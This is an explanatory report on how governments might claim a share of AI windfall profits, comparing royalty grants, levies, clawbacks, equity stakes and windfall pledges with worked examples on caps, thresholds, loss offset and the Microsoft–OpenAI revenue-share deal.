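# Revenue-Contingent Public Claims and Other Ways to Share AI Windfall Gains

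## Why public claims on AI gains are proposed, and the five main kinds

A public claim on AI gains is a legal arrangement that gives a government, or a fund acting for the public, part of the money that companies make from artificial intelligence. Most of these arrangements are contingent claims, meaning that the size of the payment depends on how the company does. The payment may be based on the company's profit, the value of its shares or, in a revenue-contingent claim, its sales before costs are deducted. Until a few years ago the subject was mostly a theoretical debate about "robot taxes", as Faivre and Cen recount in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By 2026 US senators had written bills, and some AI companies had made their own offers. The senators and companies all had in mind a possible windfall gain, meaning profit far above what was needed to make the investment worthwhile.

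### Why ordinary taxes might miss an AI windfall

Governments already tax wages, spending and profit, and if AI makes a country richer, those taxes ought to bring in more. The worry is that AI would move income from places governments tax well to places they tax badly.

Labour income is the main source of tax revenue in rich countries. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out what would happen to this revenue under transformative AI, meaning machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work. They use the textbook formula Y = AKᵅL¹⁻ᵅ, where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the state of technology, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. Wages make up the remaining 1 − α. A wage tax can't collect more than total wages, so the most it can raise as a share of output falls towards zero as α approaches one. If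 α is 0.4, wages are 60 percent of output, and a 30 percent tax on them raises 18 percent of output. If α is 0.9, the same tax raises only 3 percent, and output would have to grow sixfold for it to raise as much money as before.

Profits go to far fewer people than wages do. Each person has only one brain, but people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) give US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). They expect AI services to be even more concentrated. Training a leading model costs so much that a handful of companies dominate, and a company with a better model can run it on all its available hardware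 almost at once.

A tax on company profit could in principle make up for lost taxes on wages. But much of what an AI company owns is intangible, and *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI usage, warns of profit shifting, which means booking profit in a low-tax country rather than where the company earned it. AI companies can transfer ownership of their digital assets to an affiliate abroad, as other digital multinationals have done. In the model behind *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), ordinary corporate tax falls on "an almost empty base", meaning there is almost nothing for it to tax. A levy on AI revenue does raise money in that model, though a high enough rate lowers output. A tax on robots collects little because physical machines earn little rent. Growiec and colleagues, by contrast, expect computing hardware and robots to be the scarce factor in the long run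 and to earn nearly all income. If they are right, the windfall may go to the owners of data centres, and a claim only on the developers of AI models would miss it.

There is evidence that existing taxes would do better than this. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, cite a working paper in which the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner ran several AI scenarios through projections of the US federal budget. AI improved the budget in every scenario, leaving federal debt in three decades 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP below the official projection of 175 percent. Even in the best case, debt rose from 101 percent of GDP to about 126 percent. The budget improved most in the scenario where workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to those at the top, although wage taxes would lose the most revenue there. The tax system collected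 only a fraction of the new capital income, because the United States taxes such income lightly. If it had taxed that income at ordinary rates, debt would have fallen below its present share of GDP. These scenarios are milder than the one Korinek and Lockwood study, though, because losing millions of jobs is far less severe than losing nearly all paid work.

### Rent and quasi-rent

How much of a windfall a state can take without discouraging future investment depends on whether the profit is an economic rent or a quasi-rent. An economic rent is a return above the minimum investors would need, before investing, to undertake the activity. A quasi-rent looks just as excessive after the investment is made, but it compensates investors for their earlier risk and cost.

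Suppose ten laboratories each spend $1 billion on a new model, only one will succeed, and nobody can tell beforehand which. Investors will put up the money if they expect to get back an average of $1.10 for every dollar. The laboratories spend $10 billion in total, so the winner has to bring in $11 billion. If it brings in exactly that, its whole $10 billion profit is quasi-rent, because investors would not have funded the ten attempts without the prospect of it, even though newspapers will call an elevenfold return a windfall. A 50% tax on that profit would leave the winner with $6 billion, or 60 cents for each dollar spent on the ten attempts, and investors who expected such a tax would not fund the next ten.

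If the winner brings in $20 billion, the extra $9 billion is rent, and the state could take all of it without deterring any investors.

A tax office can see the winner's accounts but not the odds it faced. If the chance of success had been one in twenty, the winner would have needed $22 billion to justify the risk, and the same $20 billion would contain no rent. Korinek and Lockwood argue that a tax on rent does not reduce efficiency, while a tax on the normal return (the return investors require for the risk they take) discourages investment. They concede that high returns after the fact may only compensate investors for bearing risk. A tax can avoid this problem if the state also bears its share of the losses, known as loss offset, but they think this is hard to put into practice.

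People disagree over whether AI profits are, or will be, rent or quasi-rent. Those who see rent point to a market with few companies, enormous entry costs, and perhaps natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. Those who see quasi-rent point to the companies' spending. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, want a public fund partly as insurance against their own "struggle for profitability". Growiec and colleagues suggest that the industry is deliberately keeping its prices low to grow fast, which would fit either view. Today's losses may be a cost that later profits have to repay, or the cost of gaining a monopoly that will repay them many times over.

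Share prices make it even harder to tell rent from ordinary returns. When an investor buys shares at a price that already reflects expected monopoly profits, the rent goes to the seller. A tax introduced after the sale then falls on the buyer, who may be earning only an ordinary return.

### The five kinds of claim

Proposals for a public share differ in the legal act that creates the claim and in what the claim counts.

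In a royalty grant, a public agency gives a company money for research, and the contract requires the company to repay it as a percentage of sales. If the project fails and there are no sales, the company owes nothing. Because repayment depends on sales, the agency does not need to argue with the company about costs, but a company that sells at a loss still has to pay. The obligation applies only to companies that took the money.

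A levy is set by statute and applies to every company the statute covers, including those that never received public support. Legislators can choose almost any base. A bill that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced in September 2026 would tax digital advertising revenue, the use of AI, and the "excess profits" of AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). An excess-profits levy applies only to profit above a normal return, so how much of the quasi-rent it takes along with the rent depends on how that return is defined. Another bill, which Osmonbekov described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), would tax tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, whether or not anyone makes a profit.

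Clawbacks and upside sharing are clauses in a subsidy contract. A clawback recovers the subsidy when the company breaks a condition, for instance by failing to build a promised factory. The amount depends on the subsidy rather than on the company's success, so a clawback is not a contingent claim, and a company that keeps its promises owes nothing under it, however much it earns. Under upside sharing, the state and the company agree on a forecast of the company's returns when the state grants the subsidy, and the state takes a share of any returns above it. The amount the state receives therefore depends heavily on how high the forecast is set.

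The public gets an equity stake when a company issues shares to it or to a fund that holds them on its behalf, or when the state buys existing shares. A holder of 10 percent of the shares gets 10 percent of any dividend and of the company's value, whether that value rises or falls. Because the stake's value depends on what investors expect the company to earn, it can be worth a great deal years before there is any profit to tax. Shares may also carry votes. The state does not always need new money to acquire them. The US government used leftover grant money from the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, to acquire its stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

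A windfall pledge is a company's advance promise to give away part of any extremely large profit. The best-known design is the Windfall Clause. The company chooses the profit level at which payments start, and it can set that level so high that it would pay nothing in any ordinary future.

### Whether companies owe the public a share

One argument for a public share is that the public contributed to building AI. Developers trained their models on text, pictures and code that millions of people had made, often without asking or paying them. Faivre and Cen put the training data at about 240 billion tokens for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and 15 trillion for Meta's more recent Llama 3. Two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, treat a public shareholding as partial compensation for the use of this data, since the models would be worthless without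 it. Governments also paid for university research on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's models, for decades before anyone could sell the results. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a statement from his office, "When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth." The statement cites the public funds of Norway and Alaska, which grew out of oil.

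The usual reply is that using an input does not make a company liable for a share of its profit. The models would also be worthless without chips and electricity, whose suppliers are paid a price. Oil belonged to the state and is used up when burned, whereas training a model on a web page leaves the page intact. Governments publish research so that anyone may use it, and get their return through better products and ordinary taxes. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors, a US court held that training a model on their books was fair use, which the law allows without permission. Even if there is a debt, it is unclear who is owed. Writers and artists seem to have a stronger claim than taxpayers at large, and Sanders speaks of "the collective knowledge of humanity", but most of humanity would get nothing from an American fund.

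These points weaken the case for a claim this large and for the state as the claimant. They do less to answer the underlying complaint, because most of the writers, unlike the chipmakers, were not paid for what they supplied.

The other argument is that AI may harm people who own no part of it, so the public should hold something that pays out if disruption comes. Faivre and Cen collect cases in which AI puts costs on outsiders. In one, the electricity company AEP Ohio told households to expect bills to go up by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Job loss is the larger fear. Sixteen Nobel laureates warned in the summer of 2026 that AI could displace workers, as Schena reported in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026). In a Gallup survey that August, 27 percent of respondents worried that technology could soon make their job obsolete.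 Korinek and Lockwood describe public shareholdings as insurance, because returns stay modest if AI stalls and probably rise if AI transforms the economy and revenue from wage taxes dwindles.

By contrast, Gordon and Patel would improve the taxation of capital income in general rather than single out AI. Much of the gain from replacing workers will probably go to the companies that replace them, such as banks or call-centre operators, and a claim on AI developers would not capture it. They add that a tax on AI use high enough to slow the technology down would also reduce the revenue. For a specific harm, a charge on its cause may work better than a share of anyone's profit. For example, Ohio now makes large data centres pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted electricity capacity for up to twelve years, even if they use less.

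The objection is strong against a tax on AI use and weaker against a claim on profit. Gordon and Patel accept that a tax on a true windfall would not reduce the investment behind it, but they doubt that the present tax system could capture such a windfall or that much money would come in soon. Their alternative also suits the United States better than most countries, because so many AI companies and their owners are there. A country that buys its AI from abroad could tax its own residents' capital income heavily and still collect little of the windfall.

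Equity has received most of the attention in late 2026, chiefly because of Sanders's bill for a 50 percent public stake in the largest AI companies and OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake to the US government. The Irish Times reported the offer in *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). The debate is now as much about whether a law or a private deal should create the stake as about how large it should be. Neither Sanders's bill nor Kelly's had a co-sponsor when Roll Call compared them in September.

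## How the base, threshold and cap decide what the public collects

Sanders's bill and OpenAI's offer are easy to compare because both are percentages of a company's shares. A 5 percent royalty and a 5 percent shareholding cannot be compared as directly because they have different bases, meaning the amounts to which the rates apply. The royalty can bring in ten times as much from the same company. A claim may also have a threshold, the level at which payment starts, and a cap, the most the public can collect.

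### One company, three outcomes

Suppose an agency gives a company a $100 million grant to develop an AI product. Over the next ten years, the company might fail and sell nothing, have an ordinary success with $4 billion of revenue and $0.4 billion of profit, or have a windfall with $1 trillion of revenue and $400 billion of profit. All the sums below are ten-year totals, with no discount for later payments and no allowance for ordinary taxes.

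The windfall revenue of $100 billion a year is easier to imagine than the profit. OpenAI told investors that its revenue was already running at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of September, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). However, it still spends more than two dollars for every dollar it earns.

The public could hold any of four claims on this company. The agency could write a 5 percent royalty into the grant contract, either capped at 1.5 times the grant or uncapped. The legislature could impose a 25 percent levy on profit above 10 percent of revenue. Or the agency could take 5 percent of the shares in return for its money. The table counts the shareholding as 5 percent of profit, assuming the company pays out all its profit and never issues new shares.

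| Claim | Failure | Ordinary success (share of profit) | Windfall (share of profit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% royalty, capped at $150 million | 0 | $150 million (37.5%) | $150 million (0.04%) |
| 5% royalty, no cap | 0 | $200 million (50%) | $50 billion (12.5%) |
| 25% levy on profit above 10% of revenue | 0 | 0 | $75 billion (18.75%) |
| 5% shareholding | 0 | $20 million (5%) | $20 billion (5%) |

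In the ordinary success, the threshold is 10 percent of $4 billion, or $0.4 billion. That equals the company's whole profit, so the levy collects nothing. In the windfall, the threshold is $100 billion, which leaves $300 billion to tax.

The ranking of the claims depends almost entirely on the outcome. The capped royalty brings in more than seven times as much as the shareholding from an ordinary success, but the shareholding brings in 133 times as much as the capped royalty from a windfall.

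### Caps and thresholds

The 5 percent royalty is capped at $150 million, so the company stops paying once its revenue reaches $3 billion. In the windfall, it reaches that point after 0.3 percent of its $1 trillion in sales and owes nothing on the rest. A royalty grant with such a cap is nearly worthless as a claim on a windfall gain.

It may still be useful to an agency that only wants to recycle its budget, but the agency gets all its money back only if at least two in three of its projects reach the cap.

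The loss from a cap is easy to overlook because windfalls are so rare that an agency might never see one. Suppose a funded company has a 90 percent chance of failure, a 9 percent chance of an ordinary success and a 1 percent chance of a windfall. On average, the capped royalty then returns $15 million per grant and the uncapped one $518 million, of which $500 million comes from the windfall. If the chance of a windfall is only 0.1 percent and the chance of an ordinary success is 9.9 percent, the uncapped royalty still returns about $70 million, more than two-thirds of it from the windfall. A cap is an easy concession in a negotiation because nearly all the money it removes is money the agency would probably never have received from any particular company.

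Companies want a cap so that they and their investors know the most the company could owe. An agency that wants to spare small companies can use a threshold instead. If the 5 percent royalty started only after the first $10 billion of revenue, the agency would collect nothing from the ordinary success, giving up $200 million, and $49.5 billion from the windfall, giving up $500 million. The cap costs it $50 million in the ordinary success and $49.85 billion in the windfall.

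The amount collected also depends on how the law defines the threshold. The levy in the example exempts profit up to 10 percent of revenue, so the exemption grows with the company. A flat exemption of $0.4 billion would spare the ordinary success just as well and would raise $99.9 billion from the windfall instead of $75 billion. A threshold based on revenue also exempts large profits earned on thin margins, so a company with $1,000 billion of revenue and a 9 percent margin would pay nothing on $90 billion of profit. But a flat exemption treats a company that had to invest $500 billion in data centres the same as one that invested $1 billion, so some excess-profits levies set the threshold as a return on invested capital.

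### How much of the profit a royalty takes

The same 5 percent royalty takes half the profit of the ordinary success and an eighth of the profit in the windfall. To see why, call the royalty rate r, the profit margin before the royalty m, and total sales S. The royalty is r × S and the profit is m × S, so the royalty's share of the profit is

(r × S) / (m × S) = r/m.

A royalty on sales takes a share of profit equal to the royalty rate, r, divided by the profit margin, so the share does not depend on the company's size. With r at 5 percent, the royalty takes half the profit when the margin is 10 percent and one-eighth when it is 40 percent. At a 5 percent margin it takes all the profit, and at a 3 percent margin it turns the profit into a loss equal to 2 percent of sales.

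The main weakness of a revenue base is that a royalty takes the largest share of profit from companies that barely make money and the smallest from those with the highest margins, even though high-margin companies are more likely to be earning economic rent. The royalty's effect on the decision to invest depends heavily on the margin investors expect.

The levy, by contrast, takes a larger share of profit as the margin grows. If its rate is t and its threshold is a margin h, it takes t × (m − h)/m of the profit once the margin m is above h. In the example, that share is zero at a 10 percent margin and rises towards 25 percent. The levy overtakes the uncapped royalty at a margin of 30 percent, where each brings in 5 percent of sales. A shareholding takes the same share of profit at any margin. A 5 percent royalty brings in more than a 5 percent claim on profit, unless a cap stops it, because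 no company's profit exceeds its sales.

The levy does well at high margins, which a company can reach only after it stops losing money. Dina puts OpenAI's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 at −109 percent, with revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Adjusted figures usually leave out items such as stock-based pay. A 5 percent royalty would have raised $500 million that quarter and made the loss about 5 percent bigger, while a levy on profit would have raised nothing.

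OpenAI's audited accounts show revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). PitchBook (2026) gives $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and Dina gives $6.7 billion for the second. Adding the third quarter brings the total to about $39 billion in less than three years. A 5 percent royalty on that revenue would have raised almost $2 billion, even though OpenAI made an operating loss in every one of these periods.

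The ten-year totals don't show the value of early payment. At 5 percent interest, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth 61 cents today. Early payment also leaves the public safer if the company later collapses.

The timing of losses can also change how much a levy on profit collects. Suppose the windfall company brings in $100 billion in its first five years and loses $50 billion, then brings in $900 billion in the next five and earns $450 billion. The totals are the same as before. A levy applied only to the profitable years would have a threshold of $90 billion, tax the remaining $360 billion of profit and collect $90 billion instead of $75 billion. If the law let the company deduct its earlier losses and carry forward its unused exemption, the levy would still collect $75 billion.

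### What counts as profit, revenue or value

Zitron lists an operating loss of $20.92 billion for OpenAI in 2025 and a net loss of $60.35 billion, of which $38.53 billion was attributed to OpenAI itself and the rest to holders of other interests in the group. Most of the gap between the operating loss and the net loss came from a $41.55 billion change in the recorded value of financial instruments, around the time OpenAI became a for-profit company. If OpenAI could deduct past losses from the base of a later 25 percent levy, deducting the net loss instead of the operating loss would save it almost $10 billion.

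Anthropic is a stranger case, because its rising share price increased its reported loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 but reported a loss of about $80 billion. The company had issued notes whose recorded cost rose with the value of its stock. A levy on reported net profit would have raised nothing just as a shareholding was gaining most. A sensible law would exclude such revaluations.

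Even without them, whether a company makes a profit or a loss can depend on how profit is defined. Dina reports that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent. The levy in the example would have brought in about $212 million on the adjusted figure and nothing on the unadjusted one. The 5 percent royalty would have brought in $848 million under either definition, which is a third of the adjusted profit, as the r/m rule predicts.

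Revenue is easier to observe, but it also needs a definition. Dina notes that Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer would report $100 under the first method and $80 under the second, so a 5 percent royalty would be $5 or $4. Under the levy, the company that reports the larger revenue would get the larger exemption. A one-sentence definition in the contract or statute can settle which method applies.

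A harder problem is that AI companies sell to one another. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft booked $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. That is as much as OpenAI's own revenue for the quarter. A levy on the revenue of all AI companies, including model developers and data centre owners, would apply when customers paid OpenAI and again when OpenAI paid Microsoft. A company that ran its own data centres would owe the levy only once. A levy on profit avoids the problem, because OpenAI could deduct its payments to Microsoft.

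Share value reflects expected rather than reported profit, so it avoids many of these disputes. Microsoft, for example, holds shares in OpenAI as well as a claim on its revenue. Microsoft's accounts show net losses from its OpenAI investments of $1.5 billion in the year to June 2024 and $4.8 billion in the following year, then a net gain of $6.5 billion in the year to June 2026. Over the same years, the stake's estimated market value rose far above its cost. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* puts the stake at about $135 billion, on an investment of $13 billion.

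That $135 billion is an estimate of what other investors would pay, and it could fall a long way before Microsoft sold any shares. A public holder that needed cash would have to sell shares or wait for dividends, which a company investing all its money may not pay for years. New shares can also shrink the holder's percentage. Microsoft's annual report puts its stake at about 25 percent, down during the year because of OpenAI's reorganisation and new funding. If similar changes halved the shareholding in the example before the windfall arrived, it would bring in $10 billion instead of $20 billion.

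### Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue

Private companies have already written a large contingent claim on AI revenue. Microsoft has invested at least $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 in exchange for a share of the revenue from OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). Quartz (2026) reports that the share is 20 percent, citing a source who spoke to CNBC. That is four times the royalty rate in the example. By the r/m rule, it would take half the profit of a company with a 40 percent margin and all the profit of one with a 20 percent margin.

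The two companies have since rewritten the terms. Under an October 2025 agreement, the revenue share was to last until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches or exceeds human intelligence. OpenAI said it would make the payments over a longer period. Ending a public claim on windfall gains this way would defeat its purpose, since the payments would stop just when the biggest profits became likely.

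The companies replaced it in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but subject to a total cap. In the same amendment, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue and agreed that its licence to OpenAI's models, which runs through 2032, would no longer be exclusive. Because the cap was part of a larger trade, outsiders can't tell what OpenAI gave for it.

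Neither company's announcement gave the size of the cap. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the news site The Information reported that it was $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters could not immediately verify the figure. If the figure is right, the cap is a little under three times what Microsoft invested, and OpenAI reaches it after $190 billion of revenue if it pays a 20 percent share.

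OpenAI will probably reach the cap before the payments are due to end. If its revenue stayed at September's pace of $50 billion a year, it would owe Microsoft $10 billion a year, or $42.5 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030. That is more than the cap, even if none of its earlier payments counted toward it.

The cap removes more of Microsoft's payments as OpenAI grows. Business Chief reports that the earlier deal had no ceiling and that the cap could save OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030, while PitchBook puts the change at $70 billion to $97 billion. If these estimates cover the same payments as the cap, Microsoft would have received $108 billion to $135 billion without it, and the cap removes between 65 and 72 percent of that. The higher estimate assumes that OpenAI's revenue over the period totals about $675 billion. That is a forecast of rapid growth, roughly the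 kind of success that a windfall claim is meant to share in. According to The Standard, the cap could help OpenAI make a stronger case to investors as it prepared to go public.

Microsoft could be flexible because it also owns part of OpenAI. About 25 cents of every dollar that OpenAI keeps instead of paying out belongs to Microsoft as a shareholder, before tax. On the $97 billion estimate, that comes to about $24 billion. A public agency that held only a royalty would get nothing back this way if it agreed to a cap.

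Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is good evidence that companies can define a share of AI revenue, agree on a high rate and keep paying while they lose money. At 20 percent, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would have been about $2 billion, in a quarter when OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The contract is weaker evidence that a government could get similar terms, because Microsoft provided $13 billion and computing power that OpenAI needed, and an agency offering a $100 million grant doesn't have that bargaining power.

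Outsiders also can't check how much Microsoft has collected from its revenue share. Its annual report shows $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, but that figure combines the revenue share with other commercial arrangements, such as cloud computing sales. OpenAI's accounts for 2025, as Zitron describes them, show $17.2 billion of expenses to Microsoft. A 20 percent share of OpenAI's revenue that year would account for only about $2.6 billion of those expenses.

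## How each claim changes the decision to invest

A public claim collects nothing from a project that investors decline to fund. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue avoided this problem because Microsoft paid for it with money that OpenAI needed. A government that takes a share without paying for it changes investors' calculation of whether to fund a project, and some claims change it far more than others at the same rate.

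### A royalty as an extra cost

A company that owes 5 percent of its sales revenue treats the royalty as a cost of each sale. By the r/m rule, the royalty exceeds the profit on any sale with a margin under 5 percent, so that sale is no longer worth making, even though the customer values the service at more than it costs to provide.

The company may raise its price instead and lose some customers. Suppose it spends $60 a year on serving each customer, would have 100 million customers if the service were free, and loses one million of them for every dollar it charges per year. Without a royalty, it does best by charging $80 to 20 million customers, which earns it $400 million. With a royalty of 20 percent, the rate reported for Microsoft, it does best by charging $87.50 to 12.5 million customers. It then keeps $125 million and pays about $219 million in royalties, for a total of about $344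 million, down from $400 million without the royalty.

An owner of 55 percent of the shares would also have received about $219 million, and the company would have had no reason to change its price, because the price that maximizes total profit also maximizes the other shareholders' 45 percent of it. Those shareholders would have kept $181 million instead of $125 million. This is the main theoretical argument for equity over royalties. Jensen and Thursby (2001) prove a general version for licences on university inventions in *Proofs and Prototypes for Sale*. If a royalty lowers the licensee's maximum profit, an equity stake that pays the university the same amount leaves the licensee with more.

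The loss depends on the royalty rate and the cost of serving one more customer. At 5 percent, the company in the example and the royalty holder would together lose only $2.5 million. If serving an extra customer cost nothing, no royalty rate would cause a loss, since a company that keeps 80 percent of its revenue would still choose the price that maximizes revenue. AI services are somewhere in between, because every query uses computing power.

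Royalties have a much longer history in mining. Boadway and Keen (2009), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Resource Tax Design*, explain that a royalty can close a mine early, when the price still covers the cost of digging but not the cost of digging plus the royalty. They say it is unclear how much this has mattered in practice, and many mining laws allow royalties to be waived or deferred in such cases. They also point out that in a market with few sellers, a royalty on all of them may increase their profits, because it raises all their prices at once, which they could not credibly have agreed to do among themselves. Few companies sell leading AI models, so a levy on AI revenue might also increase their profits at their customers' expense.

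### Risky projects and loss offset

The larger problem comes before there are any sales. Suppose a laboratory needs $1.5 billion to attempt a new kind of AI system. The attempt has a 2 percent chance of bringing in $100 billion and otherwise brings in nothing. Its average return is $2 billion, which is $0.5 billion more than it costs, so investors who can spread their money over many such attempts will fund it.

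Now suppose the legislature announces a 30 percent levy on the payout. Investors keep $70 billion if the attempt succeeds, so their average payout falls to $1.4 billion and they lose $0.1 billion on average. As with the ten laboratories earlier, investors who expect the levy will not pay for the attempt, and the same is true at any rate above 25 percent. Letting the winner deduct its own $1.5 billion cost hardly helps, because this only lowers the levy from $30 billion to $29.55 billion and gives no deduction for the 49 in 50 attempts that fail.

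A cash-flow tax with full loss offset solves the problem by treating costs and receipts alike. Each year's tax base is the company's sales receipts minus everything it spends that year on inputs, including buildings and equipment. The company cannot deduct interest, because it has already deducted whatever it bought with the loan. When the base is negative, the state pays the company the tax rate times the shortfall. Specialists in resource taxation call this a Brown tax, after the economist E. Cary Brown, who analysed it in 1948.

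Call the cost of a project C and its average payoff P. Without tax, it is worth P − C to investors. With a tax at rate t, the state pays tC of the cost and takes tP of the payoff, so the project is worth

(1 − t)P − (1 − t)C = (1 − t)(P − C).

As long as t is below 100 percent, the tax doesn't change which projects are worth funding, so economists call it neutral. In the example, a 30 percent tax refunds $450 million of the laboratory's $1.5 billion cost. Investors put in the remaining $1.05 billion and get back $1.4 billion on average, so the attempt is worth $350 million to them. The state gets back $600 million on average for its $450 million.

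The state also takes on 30 percent of the risk. Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave argued in 1944 that a tax with full loss offset could therefore encourage people to take more risk. An investor who was willing to risk $7 million before the tax can put $10 million into the same projects afterwards, receive $3 million from the state, and face the same gains and losses as before. *Taxation of Corporate Capital Income* applies similar reasoning to the ordinary corporate tax and concludes that the tax leaves the incentive to invest "basically unaffected", because the state absorbs part of the uncertainty along with part of the return. This conclusion is more convincing for a large company, which can deduct a failed project's losses from its other profits, than for a start-up with only one project.

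A company that made all fifty attempts would spend $75 billion, receive $100 billion and owe 30 percent of its $25 billion profit, or $7.5 billion. If fifty separate start-ups made the same attempts and the state gave no refunds for losses, the one winner would owe $29.55 billion, because it could deduct only its own $1.5 billion. An excess-profits levy without loss offset would therefore favour companies that are already big.

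Refunds are politically awkward, though. If OpenAI's negative cash flow in 2025 had equaled its $20.92 billion operating loss, a 30 percent tax with full loss offset would have required the government to send it about $6.3 billion for that year. The usual compromise is to let companies carry losses forward, with interest, and deduct them from later profits. Boadway and Keen explain that this is worth as much as a refund only if the project eventually earns enough to use up its losses, or if the state refunds the tax value of any unused losses at the end. Most of the fifty start-ups would never earn anything, so they would depend on that final refund.

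### Why a profit tax resembles a shareholding

A state that pays 30 percent of a project's costs and collects 30 percent of its receipts is in much the same position as an investor who holds 30 percent of the shares and has no vote. *Rent Taxes and Royalties in Designing Fiscal Regimes for Non-Renewable Resources* (Boadway and Keen 2014) includes equity participation among the arrangements that can be made equivalent to a tax on rent. A "carried interest", under which the state pays for its stake out of its later share of the profit, can also be made equivalent, as long as the state pays interest on what it owes.

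The equivalence fails if the state gets its shares for nothing. The table applies several claims, all agreed before the investment, to the $1.5 billion attempt. For the royalty, it assumes that the $100 billion is profit on sales of $250 billion.

| Claim | Investors pay | Investors keep if it succeeds | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 billion | $100 billion | +$0.5 billion |
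| 30% levy on the payout, no loss offset | $1.5 billion | $70 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 30% of shares, free to the state | $1.5 billion | $70 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 30% cash-flow tax, full loss offset | $1.05 billion | $70 billion | +$0.35 billion |
| 30% of shares, state pays 30% of the cost | $1.05 billion | $70 billion | +$0.35 billion |
| 5% royalty, no grant | $1.5 billion | $87.5 billion | +$0.25 billion |
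| 5% royalty with a $150 million grant | $1.35 billion | $87.5 billion | +$0.4 billion |

Korinek and Lockwood write that public shareholdings can potentially capture AI returns without distorting investment. They have in mind a government that buys its shares with tax revenue. But a law that required every new AI company to give the government 30 percent of its shares for free would stop the same projects as a 30 percent levy on winners.

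A royalty grant gives a partial loss offset, because the state pays some of the cost and requires no repayment if the project fails. A $150 million grant makes up for more than half of the value the project loses to the royalty, but a laboratory that could raise all its money privately would do better to decline it.

### Taxing rent at high rates

Korinek and Lockwood's result that a tax on rent does not reduce efficiency comes from a version of their production formula without labour, Y = AKᵞF¹⁻ᵞ. A and K are still technology and capital, F is a fixed factor, such as land, that nobody can make more of, and γ is the share of output that goes to K. Taxing the income from K discourages saving, so there is less K later, but taxing the income from F doesn't change how much F there is. When the government can't raise consumption taxes any further, the best policy is to tax F until owning more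 of it is no longer correlated with being better off. If the government can't tell the two kinds of income apart and has to tax them at one rate, the best rate is still higher than it would be without F.

They suggest radio spectrum, satellite orbits and some unique datasets as fixed factors in an AI economy, and they extend the argument to monopoly profits. But some factors only look fixed. The known deposits of rare earths, which chipmakers need, are limited today, but companies may find more if they invest. Similarly, the profits of the company with the best model may look like income from land when they are quasi-rents.

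With a cash-flow tax, the tax office doesn't have to know the odds a winner faced. In the example, $75 billion of the winner's $100 billion covers the cost of the fifty attempts, and only $25 billion is rent. The refunds to the other 49 bring the state's net revenue down to the tax rate times $25 billion.

Weinzierl, a Harvard economist, worries less about discouraging investment. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he points out that taxes on capital are common in practice, whatever the theory says, and suggests that they help make an economic system legitimate. That benefit may be worth more than the lost investment. He also thinks that discouraging investment would be a minor concern once AI had made everything abundant. That seems right, but today's investors are still deciding whether to fund the AI that would create that abundance.

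### When the state changes the terms

The analysis so far assumes that the state keeps to the rate it announces. Suppose it promises a 20 percent levy on the payout, which leaves the $1.5 billion attempt worth $0.1 billion to investors on average. They fund it, and it succeeds. Their money is now sunk, meaning that stopping would not recover it. The state could raise the levy to 60 percent and the company would carry on selling, provided its revenue still covered its running costs. If investors think beforehand that there is a one-in-four chance of this increase, they expect to keep an average of $70 billion from a success instead of $80 billion. The attempt then loses $0.1 billion on average, and they don't fund it, even if the state would have kept its promise.

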